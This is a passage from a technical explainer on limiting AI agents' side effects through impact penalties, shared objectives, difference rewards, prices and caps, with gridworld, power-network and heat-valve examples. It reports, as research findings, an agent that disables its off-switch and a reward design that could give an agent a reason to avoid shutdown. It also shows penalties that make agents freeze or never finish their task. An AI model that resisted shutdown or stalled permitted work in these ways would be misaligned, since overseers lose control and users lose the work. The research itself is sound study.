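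Turner and colleagues avoid this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The penalty for removing the vase applies only once, when the agent collects the reward, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back.

However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no penalty. To catch such effects, designers use *inaction rollouts*. They simulate the future once after the action and once after doing nothing, keeping the agent idle from then on in both cases, and compare the results.

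| Baseline | Comparison | Interference | Offsetting | Delayed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | Yes | No | Charged when they happen |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | No | Yes | Charged when they happen |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | No | No | Missed without rollouts |

Rollouts do not fully solve the problem. In the later paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless someone closes the door. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is part of the new baseline, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The original inaction baseline handles this case correctly, and the paper recommends it for that reason.

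Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is useful. Lindner and colleagues conclude that existing baselines either permit both kinds of offsetting or prevent both. One proposed solution permits offsetting but keeps rewarding the agent for as long as the task's result lasts, so that it leaves the rescued vase alone. Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, and that some tasks have no final result to reward.

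Doing nothing may not be safe. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no impact. A controller in a chemical plant would have the same problem, since a tank may overflow if the outlet valve never moves.

### Experiments in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested three impact measures with each of the three baselines. Relative reachability and attainable utility worked well in all three of their gridworlds when combined with the stepwise baseline.

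An agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi restaurant and 0.98 in the world with the vase on the belt, so those two worlds mainly test whether the penalty itself causes harm. The third world tests whether the penalty prevents harm. A box blocks the agent's way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The agent with no penalty scored 0, as did every agent that used the older return-to-baseline measure. Agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility had nearly perfect scores.

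For each combination, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best true performance, a score that included safety and was hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a score for a real task would have little need for an impact measure.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds and changed one feature of AUP at a time:

| Agent | Crate in corner | Person in the way | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Moving pallet |
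|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The auxiliary goals were random, so they contained no information about crates or people. The default was 30 goals, but five were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that many goals depend on the same things, so protecting a few arbitrary ones tends to protect the one that matters. The full method had a perfect model of each world. A version that learned without a model disabled its off-switch because it compared only a single step and missed most of the delayed effect.

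The future-task method did well in puzzles where an agent collects coins and can push boxes into places where they get stuck. With two coins, an ordinary agent caused two side effects per game, and so did one rewarded for being able to return to the start. The exact future-task method caused none. With three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, but an approximate neural-network version averaged about one side effect, compared with three for the ordinary agent.

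### Larger worlds

Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. The room with the vase has 121 pairs, but a world with a billion states has a billion billion. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much larger test and wrote that impact measures needed more research before they could work in such worlds.

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many adjacent cells are alive. An agent moves around and earns points by, for example, building gray patterns in marked places. The grid also contains green patterns that do not affect the score, and the agent can destroy them just by walking past. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, explains that SafeLife measures this damage by running the world for another 1,000 steps after the agent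 finishes and comparing the green cells with those in a world where the agent never existed. If the agent destroys four of seven green cells, the side effect score is 4/7. In tests of agents with different amounts of training, side effects did not always rise or fall steadily with capability.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) adapted AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress observations of the grid into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares the results with those of the same learning method without a penalty.

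| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy version) | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting value, prevented more damage in two of the three tasks where the grid was otherwise still. The agent also earned less reward with this penalty. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered around and usually earned no reward.

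AUP worked in a world far too large for the earlier methods, although its benefit varied widely between tasks. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested agents in the same grids used for training. The agents' behavior also remained sensitive to the penalty's weight. The standard value was 0.1, and agents became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

### Language-model agents

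Few published tests of impact penalties on language-model agents seem to exist. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' risky tool use through evaluations and through guard programs that restrict which tools an agent can call. One guard, POLAR, blocks calls that are hard to reverse. This resembles reachability, but it is a ban rather than a penalty.

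In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein tested a penalty on agents that shared a code repository. One agent could do another a favor by changing a file, but the obvious change would break an absent team's software, though a harmless alternative always existed. Without the penalty, agents did the favor in 77.5 percent of tasks, and 43.9 percent of those favors harmed the absent team. A penalty for harmful favors lowered these figures to 70.5 and 24.1 percent. Harmful favors therefore fell by half, from about 34 to 17 per 100 tasks, while favors overall fell by only seven per 100. This penalty targeted a known harm to a known neighbor, so the result provides little evidence about penalties on change in general.

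*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method closer to AUP. It replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from other language models, and it raises $\lambda$ after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless one. In a text adventure game, one setting reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with about the same reward. The method still needs a harmless baseline action, and someone has to recognize harm when it occurs.

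### A penalty on the heat valve

In the heat-valve example, the unit's cost is $(1-u)^2$ and the neighbor's is $2u^2$. Suppose the baseline is a closed valve and the impact measure is $u$. The unit then minimizes $(1-u)^2 + \lambda u$, which gives $u = 1 - \lambda/2$ until the valve closes at $\lambda = 2$. The costs below exclude the penalty.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Setting $u$ | Unit's cost | Neighbor's cost | Total |
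|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 4/3 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 5/3 | 1/6 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A weight of 4/3 gives the best joint setting. A lower weight protects the neighbor too little, and a weight of 2 or more stops the unit from using the valve at all. AUP has a similar limit in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues. Reaching the goal ends the game, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and an agent with a $\lambda$ above 1 therefore never finishes its task.

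The best weight $\lambda$ depends on the neighbor's costs. If the neighbor's cost were $4u^2$ instead of $2u^2$, the best weight would be 8/5. The designer therefore needs to know these costs to choose $\lambda$, even though a general penalty is attractive because it seems to work without this knowledge.

The designer must also choose the baseline from which impact is measured. Suppose the valve was already at 2/3 when the agent took over, and the penalty is $\lambda|u - 2/3|$. Any weight of 2/3 or more keeps the valve exactly there, and no weight brings it down to 1/3, because closing the valve would both reduce the unit's cooling and incur a penalty. A penalty measured from the starting state therefore discourages the agent from reducing harm that is already happening. Lindner and colleagues raise a related concern that an impact penalty would discourage good side effects, such as capturing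 carbon dioxide when an agent discovers a free way to do so while doing its job.

Finally, the designer must decide which variables the penalty covers. If the unit can also release heat into the unmonitored stream from the earlier example, penalizing only $u$ leads it to send nearly all the heat there. The harm to the neighbor then rises from 2 to about 5, even at the penalty weight that was ideal for the valve.

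A penalty can also cause harm if it measures the right variable in the wrong units. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No penalty weight fixes this, because a high weight stops production and a low one still favors the toxic process.

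### Finding a safe weight

Supporters of impact penalties have a practical way to choose the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. The designer can start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. *Conservative Agency* suggests this approach, and *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the same work, reports that experiments support it.

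The method works well at first with the heat valve. As $\lambda$ falls below 2, the valve opens gradually and the total cost declines. But the designer still needs to know when to stop lowering $\lambda$, and the unit keeps benefiting long after the neighbor's losses exceed its gains.

The method fails if the valve can only be fully open or fully closed. The unit then keeps it closed at any weight above 1 and opens it at any weight below 1. A designer who gradually lowers the weight sees no activity until the total cost jumps from 1 to 2. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of weights may be narrow enough for a designer to skip over it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that an agent may foresee long-term harm that its designers do not, so the designers could mistake an unsafe weight for a safe one.

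Naiff and Goel nevertheless argue that teaching an agent what counts as a large impact should be easier than teaching it human values. People who disagree about whether a change is good can often agree that it is big. Designers can also be cautious and treat an action as high-impact if anyone affected would consider it so. This argument is reasonable for rare, drastic actions, such as deleting a database. It is less helpful for the heat valve, where any useful setting affects the neighbor and designers must decide how much effect is acceptable.

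### Harm that does not limit the agent

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both measure what the agent could do after acting. They detect harm to a neighboring system only if it changes those abilities, so they may miss the harm when the agent doesn't depend on that system.

Suppose $x$ describes everything the auxiliary goals depend on and $y$ describes the neighbor's condition. If an action changes only $y$, and $y$ never affects $x$, then $Q_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ for every auxiliary goal, so the penalty is zero however badly the neighbor fares. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their SafeLife paper that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values do not reflect.

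The random goals did protect the person in the small gridworld, and that result is fair evidence for the penalty. Those goals covered every state of the gridworld, and each state included the person's condition. In a larger world, where an agent learns its goals from what it can see, nothing guarantees that those goals will depend on the state of a factory downstream.

Relative reachability can also cover the neighbor if the designer includes the neighbor's condition in the list of states. The agent is then penalized for permanent damage, because it makes some states unreachable. But much of the harm in earlier sections was reversible. The unit can close its heat valve at any time, so if the measure ignores how long states take to reach, opening the valve has zero impact, even though the neighbor suffers a loss of 2. Similarly, the office agent could have reinstated the team meeting it canceled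 to free a room, so the penalty would have been small or zero.

Naiff and Goel describe Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent penalized for gaining power can create a second agent and let it gain the power instead, because the penalty covers only the first agent's abilities. A penalty on losing abilities does not have this loophole, but a more powerful agent can do more damage while keeping all its own options open.

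Another approach measures the world instead of the agent. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal to track billions of quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalize changes in any of them. This would cover both neighbors and second agents. But the designer must still decide how much each quantity matters. If impact meant the amount of mass moved, a tiny shift in the planets' orbits would count for more than the death of everyone on Earth.

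A designer could also add the neighbor's goals to AUP's auxiliary set. This requires knowing those goals. Rewards based on other agents' welfare, covered in the next section, have the same requirement.

### Many small impacts

A limit that works for one agent may fail when many agents follow it. Suppose ten units send heat to the same neighbor, each with its valve at 0.1, and the harm is twice the square of the total heat. Judged alone, each unit does harm of $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$, which adds up to 0.2 for all ten. But the total heat is 1, so the actual harm is 2, ten times that sum.

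The gap comes from using a baseline in which no other unit is active. If the other nine units instead keep their valves open in the baseline, each unit's impact is $2(1^2 - 0.9^2) = 0.38$. The ten impacts then add up to 3.8, almost twice the actual harm.

For the same reason, a separate limit on each of Virginia's data centers would have missed most of the danger to the grid.

A stricter limit would help, but whoever sets it needs to know how many units there are. To keep the total harm at 0.2, ten units would each have to stay at about 0.03, and a hundred units at about 0.003.

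## Objectives and prices that include the neighbors' costs

An impact penalty discourages change whether or not anyone minds it. A designer who knows what the neighbors could lose can instead count those losses in the unit's objective, or charge the unit for them. Control engineers have studied shared objectives in detail for plants where several controllers plan ahead at the same time.

### Controllers that plan ahead

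In *model predictive control*, a controller uses a model of its unit to predict the results of different sequences of moves. It picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost but makes only the first move, then measures the unit again and makes a new plan.

One controller could plan for a whole plant, but Venkat explains in *Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2006) that operators resist this, mostly for organizational reasons. Someone would have to maintain a model of the entire plant, operators want to take one unit offline without disturbing the rest, and the parts may have different owners. Most plants therefore give each unit its own controller.

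Separate controllers that ignore each other can perform very badly. In Venkat's simulation of two linked polystyrene plants, they took more than 50 hours to bring the reactors to new temperatures, while a central controller took about 7. Venkat also shows that controllers may fail to keep a plant stable even when they send each other their plans so that each can prepare for what the others will do.

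### Why exchanging plans is not enough

Suppose controller 1 chooses $u_1$ to minimize $(u_1 + 1.5u_2 - r_1)^2$, and controller 2 chooses $u_2$ to minimize $(1.5u_1 + u_2 - r_2)^2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are targets. Each controller's move affects the other's measurement 1.5 times as much as its own. If both targets are 5, both objectives are zero at $u_1 = u_2 = 2$, so they do not conflict.

The controllers start at zero and take turns responding to each other's latest plan. If $u_2$ is too high by 1, controller 1 lowers $u_1$ by 1.5 to compensate, and controller 2 then raises $u_2$ by 1.5 times that amount. Each round multiplies the error by 2.25.

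If both controllers instead minimize the sum of the two costs, controller 1 responds to an error of 1 with a correction of only 12/13. Each round then multiplies the error by $(12/13)^2$, shrinking it by about 15 percent.

| Round | Own costs: $u_1$, $u_2$ | Total cost | Shared cost: $u_1$, $u_2$ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 50 | 0, 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 5, −2.5 | 14.1 | 3.85, 0.30 | 1.64 |
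| 2 | 8.75, −8.13 | 71.2 | 3.57, 0.55 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 17.19, −20.78 | 360 | 3.34, 0.76 | 0.86 |

The total falls from 50 to 14 in the first round with the selfish controllers, but after that each one keeps clearing its own error by creating a larger one for the other. An engineer could also fix this example by swapping the two measurements, so that each controller controls the one it affects more. The error would then shrink by more than half in every round, even with selfish objectives. Exchanging plans is most dangerous when units affect each other strongly.

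Venkat describes three possible outcomes when selfish controllers exchange plans: they settle near the best joint plan, settle far from it, or never settle. The heat valve from the earlier examples settles far from the best joint plan. The unit's best choice is $u = 1$ whatever the neighbor plans, so exchanging plans leaves the total at 2 instead of 0.67.

A shared objective prevents the runaway because each controller's move, taken alone, can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. Controllers that move simultaneously could still overcorrect. If two controllers must supply 10 units between them and neither supplies any yet, each will plan to supply all 10. To avoid this, each controller moves only part of the way toward its new plan. If both move halfway, they supply 10 units together.

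Stewart, Venkat and colleagues prove in *Cooperative distributed model predictive control* that cooperative controllers can stop after any number of exchanges and still keep the plant stable. With enough exchanges, they arrive at the plan a central controller would choose. The proof assumes linear models and separate limits for each unit. Being able to stop early is useful because a controller may have only a second before its next move.

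### Results in simulated networks

Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed MPC Strategies with Application to Power System Automatic Generation Control*, simulated a power network of four areas connected in a row. Each area's controller adjusted its generators to keep the frequency and the flows between areas normal. They then raised demand by 25 percent in the second area and lowered it by 25 percent in the third.

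When the controllers exchanged plans but each minimized only its own cost, the generator settings in those two areas swung repeatedly between their upper and lower limits, and the network became unstable. A central controller had a cost of 7.6. Controllers with a shared objective had a cost of 9.6 with one exchange per step and 7.87 with five.

The table shows how far costs exceeded those of a central controller in this network, two smaller networks, and a chemical plant that Stewart and colleagues simulated.

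| Simulated system | Own costs, plans exchanged | Shared cost, one exchange | Shared cost, more exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two power areas | 18% | 0.3% | About 0 (five) |
| Two areas with an adjustable line | 211% | 28% | 2.3% (five) |
| Four power areas | Unstable | 26% | 3.7% (five) |
| Two reactors and a separator | 166% | 77% | 10% (ten) |

Exchanging plans worked fairly well in the simplest network. In the chemical plant, it was far better than no communication, under which the cost was about 105 times that of central control. The shared objective did better in every case, but the tests favored it because the controllers had accurate models of the systems they controlled.

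Controllers that share an objective can also get stuck when their units draw on the same limited resource. Suppose a plant has 10 tons of steam an hour. Unit A uses 8 tons and gains $1 from each, while unit B uses 2 tons and would gain $3 from each additional ton. Moving steam from A to B would help the plant, but neither controller can do this alone. If only A changed its use, using less would lower the plant's total gain, and B cannot use more until A uses less. Pannocchia notes in the encyclopedia article *Distributed Model Predictive Control* that getting stuck does not endanger stability, although it can waste money. One solution is to let both controllers plan how to divide the resource. Another is to use prices, as described below.

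### Rewarding an agent for other people's prospects

The controllers above can share an objective because one company designs them all. An AI agent in a kitchen or an office works around people whom nobody can reprogram. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, give such an agent a bonus that depends on how well others can do after it has finished:

$$r(s,a,s') = \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \begin{cases}\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ ends the task}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

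Here $r_1$ is the agent's ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The *caring coefficients* $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the weights on the agent's own reward and on other people's prospects.

$F$ depends on value functions. A value function $V(s')$ is the total reward that someone else can expect to collect starting from $s'$. The agent may be unsure which value function is correct, so it assigns each a probability $P(V)$. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose three versions of $F$:

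| Version | $F(s')$ |
|---|---|
| Expected value | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ |
| Worst case | $\min_V V(s')$ |
| No worsening | $\sum_V P(V)\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$ |

In one experiment, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for five others, who enter through different doors. With the expected-value version, the agent puts the doll close to most of the doors. With the worst-case version, it puts the doll where the distance to the farthest door is smallest. With the no-worsening version, it leaves the doll in its starting place, $s_0$, because any move would make someone worse off.

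If the caring coefficients are equal and a heat valve is already at $u = 2/3$, the no-worsening version leaves it there, as does an impact penalty measured from the starting state. The expected-value version lowers it to $1/3$.

#### Knowing what the next person needs

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their method with one in which the agent considers only what it could do itself in the future. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the extra steps the agent takes, then the extra steps the next person needs.

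| Kitchen task | Own reward only | Own future abilities | Next person's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge after making salad | 0, fails | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Clean up peanuts for someone with an allergy | 0, fails | 1, fails | 2, 0 |
| Put the salt back for someone shorter | 0, fails | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Preheat the oven for cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

An agent without an allergy can cook again after wiping the counter, so considering its own future gives it no reason to disinfect the kitchen. The considerate agent disinfects only because the researchers gave it information about the allergy. They also assumed that the other people follow fixed habits and act only after the agent has finished, so the method does not cover neighbors who react to the agent while it works.

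#### Too much consideration

In a game based on Minecraft, two agents need the only key to a factory, one after the other. If the first agent has $\alpha_2 = 0$, it keeps the key when it leaves. With a small positive $\alpha_2$, it returns the key on its way out, which reduces its own reward only a little and helps the second agent a great deal. At higher values, it also carries materials for the second agent, and the two agents' average reward falls.

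The heat valve behaves the same way. If the unit weights its neighbor's cost by $\alpha$ relative to its own, it chooses $u = 1/(1+2\alpha)$. A weight of 1 gives the lowest total cost, 0.67. With a weight of 10, the valve is almost closed and the total rises to 0.91.

The bonus can also give an agent a reason never to finish. If the next person's prospects are negative, the agent can avoid counting them by continuing to work. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the expected-value version if every step gives the agent a negative reward, later rewards count fully and the task can be finished.

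### Paying each agent for its own contribution

When many agents learn at once, a designer can reward each one according to the whole system's result. Then no agent can gain at the system's expense, a property that *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls *factored*. But this reward is a noisy measure of what each agent contributes. If 100 agents each add a random amount to the result, with a standard deviation of 1, the other 99 make the result vary by about 10, so an agent can barely detect that it has improved its own contribution by 1. Such noise may be one reason that language models in the Beer Game learned well from each firm's own costs.

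A *difference reward* subtracts what the result would have been without the agent's action:

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i)$$

$G$ is the system's result, $a$ is the list of everyone's actions, $a_{-i}$ is that list without agent $i$'s action, and $c_i$ is a default action such as doing nothing. The second term does not depend on agent $i$'s choice, so any choice that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount. In the example with 100 agents, the other 99 contributions cancel out.

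For the heat valve, with a closed valve as the default, the difference reward is

$$D = 1 - \left[(1-u)^2 + 2u^2\right]$$

This is 0 with the valve closed, 1/3 at $u = 1/3$, 0 at $u = 2/3$ and −1 with the valve fully open. If the default were a fully open valve, every value would be higher by 1, but the best setting would not change. The choice of baseline therefore matters less here than for an impact penalty.

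The choice of default action affects how noisy the reward is, and some actions have no natural "off" setting. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes replacing the default with an average over the actions the agent usually takes. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) picks the default at random from the agent's past actions.

#### Aircraft and wildfires

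In *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007), learning agents at fixed points in simulated airspace each set the spacing between the aircraft passing their point. Giving each agent its own reward reduced congestion by up to 45 percent compared with a shared reward. In a later version, *A Multiagent Approach to Managing Air Traffic Flow* (Agogino and Tumer, 2012), the reduction was up to 80 percent.

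Calculating these rewards required an extra run of the simulator for each agent. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested whether an estimate that took less computation would be good enough. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fought simulated fires. For the exact difference reward, the simulator replayed each step without one agent's firefighting but with the same random events.

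Agents trained on a shared reward ended with a burn score of 26.6 percent, where lower is better. The exact difference reward lowered it to 20.9 percent. Rewarding agents for any work next to the fire lowered it only to 24.7 percent, because agents were also rewarded for work that saved nothing.

The method that needs less computation trains a neural network, called a critic, to predict the team's result for every action an agent could have taken. Agents trained this way scored 27.0 percent, no better than with the shared reward. Four of the critics predicted the team's result well, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft.

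A critic can predict results well and still misjudge how much an action contributed, because chance affects a fire far more than any one action does. If a critic predicts a result of 1,000 with an error of 10, the prediction is excellent, but the error is too large to show whether an action added 1. A company that trains many agents on a shared system without a resettable simulator could have the same problem, and testing the critic's predictions would not reveal it.

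#### Shared blame

Even an exact difference reward can fail when several agents cause the same effect. In Moghaddasi's simulator, two crews that wet the same cell both earn nothing, because removing either one changes nothing. Similarly, if two companies leak chemicals into a water supply and either leak alone would ruin it, neither company's difference reward includes any of the damage.

Another approach, the Shapley value, averages an agent's contribution over every possible group of its teammates, which would split the blame for the leaks equally. But the number of groups grows from 256 with 8 agents to more than a trillion with 40. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a method for training language models that work together, removes one agent at a time instead of evaluating every group.

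Splitting a large system into parts can also save computing time. In *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem*, Curran and Tumer (2013) grouped air traffic agents automatically, and their method ran up to 1,000 times faster than a simpler way of enforcing strict limits. Grouping presumably works best when the groups have little effect on each other.

### Charging for harm

A regulator usually cannot rewrite a company's objective, but it can change what the company pays. Pigou proposed correcting an externality with a tax equal to the harm that a little more of the activity would cause. At the best joint setting of the heat valve, $u = 1/3$, opening the valve further raises the neighbor's cost at a rate of $4u = 4/3$. A charge of 4/3 per unit of $u$ therefore leads the unit to choose $u = 1/3$ even though it minimizes only its own cost. The best impact penalty led to the same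 setting, because a penalty on the right variable with the right weight acts as a price.

A price also works for many small units. Suppose ten units replace the original one, each with a cost of $10(0.1-u_i)^2$. Without a price, each sends 0.1 units of heat, for a total of 1. At a price of 4/3, each sends 0.033, and the total falls to the best level, 1/3. To judge whether the price is right, the regulator needs to know the total heat and the harm it does, but not the number of units.

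### Finding the price when costs are private

*Dual decomposition* finds the right price by trial and error, without requiring anyone to disclose a cost formula. A coordinator announces a price $p$ that the unit would pay its neighbor for each unit of heat. The unit reports how much heat it would send, $1 - p/2$, and the neighbor reports how much it would accept, $p/4$. If the first amount is larger, the coordinator raises the price by the difference and repeats the process.

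| Price | Unit would send | Neighbor would accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.063 |
| 1.313 | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.016 |
| 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

The price changes need to be small enough for the price to settle. If the coordinator raised the price by three times the gap, it would keep overshooting. Privacy is also limited, because a coordinator that sees replies at several prices can work out much of each party's cost formula.

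The plans do not match until the price settles. At a price of 1, the unit plans to send twice as much heat as its neighbor is ready for. Stewart and colleagues note this disadvantage of price-based coordination, which must converge before it gives a usable plan. Their own controllers can stop at any time.

Prices, however, can solve the steam problem that left those controllers stuck. At any price between $1 and $3 a ton, unit A gains by selling steam and unit B gains by buying it.

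### Misreported costs

The table is based on honest replies, but the neighbor can gain by exaggerating its cost. If its true cost is $2u^2$ but it replies as if the cost were $3u^2$, the price settles at 1.5 and the valve at 1/4. The neighbor's payment minus its true cost rises from 0.22 to 0.25, while the pair's total cost rises from 0.67 to 0.69. The unit can also gain by understating its need for the valve, which can push the price down to 0.8 and lower its combined cost and payment from 0.89 to 0.80.

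A shared objective is also vulnerable to misreporting. If the neighbor reports twice its true cost, the designer sets the valve to 1/5 instead of 1/3, and the neighbor's true cost falls from 0.22 to 0.08. Since the neighbor receives no payment for accepting heat, it gains by exaggerating its cost as much as the designer will believe.

Economists' remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. A coordinator asks both parties for their costs and chooses the setting with the lowest reported total. It charges the unit for the neighbor's reported cost and pays the neighbor the amount the unit reports saving compared with a closed valve. Each party's net result then depends on the other's costs as well as its own, much as with a difference reward, so neither gains by lying.

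Under this mechanism, when both parties report honestly, the unit pays 0.22 and the neighbor receives 0.56, so someone else has to contribute 0.33. Both parties must also disclose their costs, which dual decomposition was meant to avoid.

### Disagreement over weights

Honest parties may still disagree about how much each one's costs should count. Stewart and colleagues guarantee that their controllers approach a *Pareto optimal* plan, meaning that no change could help one unit without hurting another. This guarantee doesn't exclude any setting of the heat valve from 0 to 1, even the selfish one, because closing the valve always hurts the unit and opening it always hurts the neighbor. The weights in the shared objective determine which setting the controllers choose.

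Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show that the weight an agent gives to one person's losses can affect a third party. In their example, the agent can take a shortcut through someone's garden, and the owner loses 20 points each time anybody does. If the agent gives the owner's loss no weight, it takes the shortcut. With a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces another person to take the longer route. Different people's rewards may not be on comparable scales, and the paper offers no general solution to this problem.

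Prices answer the question implicitly, because measuring everything in money gives more weight to people who have more of it. A neighbor that badly needs cash might accept heat for half the usual price. The valve would then settle at 1/2, although the heat does just as much damage.

### Harm that nobody has modeled

All of these methods count only the harm that someone has described or measured. With a charge on the valve alone, the optimizer sends heat into the unmonitored stream, just as it does under an impact penalty. Controllers with a shared objective need a model of how each unit affects the others. The considerate kitchen agent would not disinfect the counter if it had no information about the allergy. Moghaddasi's firefighting agents lose no points for land that bulldozers strip to bare soil, because the score counts only burning.

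Negotiated prices let a neighbor respond to unexpected damage by demanding more money before accepting any heat, even if the coordinator does not know what went wrong. But the neighbor has to notice the damage and trace it to the unit. Sea life exposed to scrubber water cannot negotiate, so someone has to estimate its losses.

Some decisions also happen too quickly for negotiation. A data center switches to batteries almost instantly when the voltage drops, so a grid operator would have to charge for the protection settings in advance. The right charge for one site would depend on how many others were likely to disconnect at the same moment.

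## Constraints set for the whole system

A constraint forbids a harmful action however much the unit would gain from it, whereas a charge lets the unit decide whether the action is worth paying for. Constraints make most sense when harm jumps at some threshold, as when a power grid becomes unstable, because a charge set slightly too low could let the system cross that threshold.

### Charging for harm and forbidding it

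If a regulator knows everyone's costs, a charge and a constraint can give the same result. In the heat-valve example, a charge of 4/3 per unit of heat and a cap of 1/3 both lead the unit to choose $u = 1/3$.

The results differ when the unit's needs change faster than the regulator can respond. Suppose that on a hot day the unit's cost is $(1.3-u)^2$ instead of $(1-u)^2$:

| Rule on the hot day | Setting $u$ | Total cost |
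|---|---|---|
| Best joint setting | 0.43 | 1.13 |
| Cap of 1/3 | 0.33 | 1.16 |
| Charge of 4/3 | 0.63 | 1.25 |

The cap is a little too strict, but the charge lets through far too much heat. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a cap generally does better when the harm rises more steeply than the unit's own costs, as it does here. If the neighbor's cost were only $0.5u^2$, the best charge would beat the best cap.

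Setting the cap still requires knowing the harm to the neighbor. If that harm were $4u^2$, the right cap would be 1/5. The regulator must also know every channel, since a unit with an unmetered outlet can send its heat there instead.

### Dividing a shared limit

Suppose that units A and B both send heat to a neighbor whose cooling system fails if the total exceeds 0.6. A regulator can derive limits for the two units in four steps:

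1. State the unsafe condition of the whole system, which is total heat above 0.6.
2. Find the joint actions that cause it. These are all the settings where $u_A + u_B > 0.6$. A setting of 0.4 for A is safe if B is at 0.1 but unsafe if B is at 0.3, so A's own setting cannot reveal the danger.
3. Divide the margin between the units. With a cap of 0.3 each, the total stays within the limit whatever either unit does.
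4. Measure compliance where the units meet, which here means metering the heat that arrives through each pipe. If each meter can be wrong by 0.02, the caps should be 0.28.

Fixed caps are simple, and neither unit needs to know what the other is doing. But they forbid many safe combinations, such as 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. Equal caps allow half of the safe combinations with two units, but only about one in 2,800 with ten.

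This caution can raise the units' combined cost more than safety requires. If A's cost is $2(1-u_A)^2$ and B's is $(1-u_B)^2$, equal caps give a combined cost of 1.47. Caps of 0.53 and 0.07 are just as safe for the neighbor and lower the cost to 1.31. To find them, the regulator must either learn both units' costs or let the units trade their allowances.

In 1990 the United States Congress capped total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants and let their owners buy and sell allowances. A taller smokestack does not reduce the number of allowances a plant needs. However, trading does not control where the remaining sulfur lands.

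### How local decisions drift toward danger

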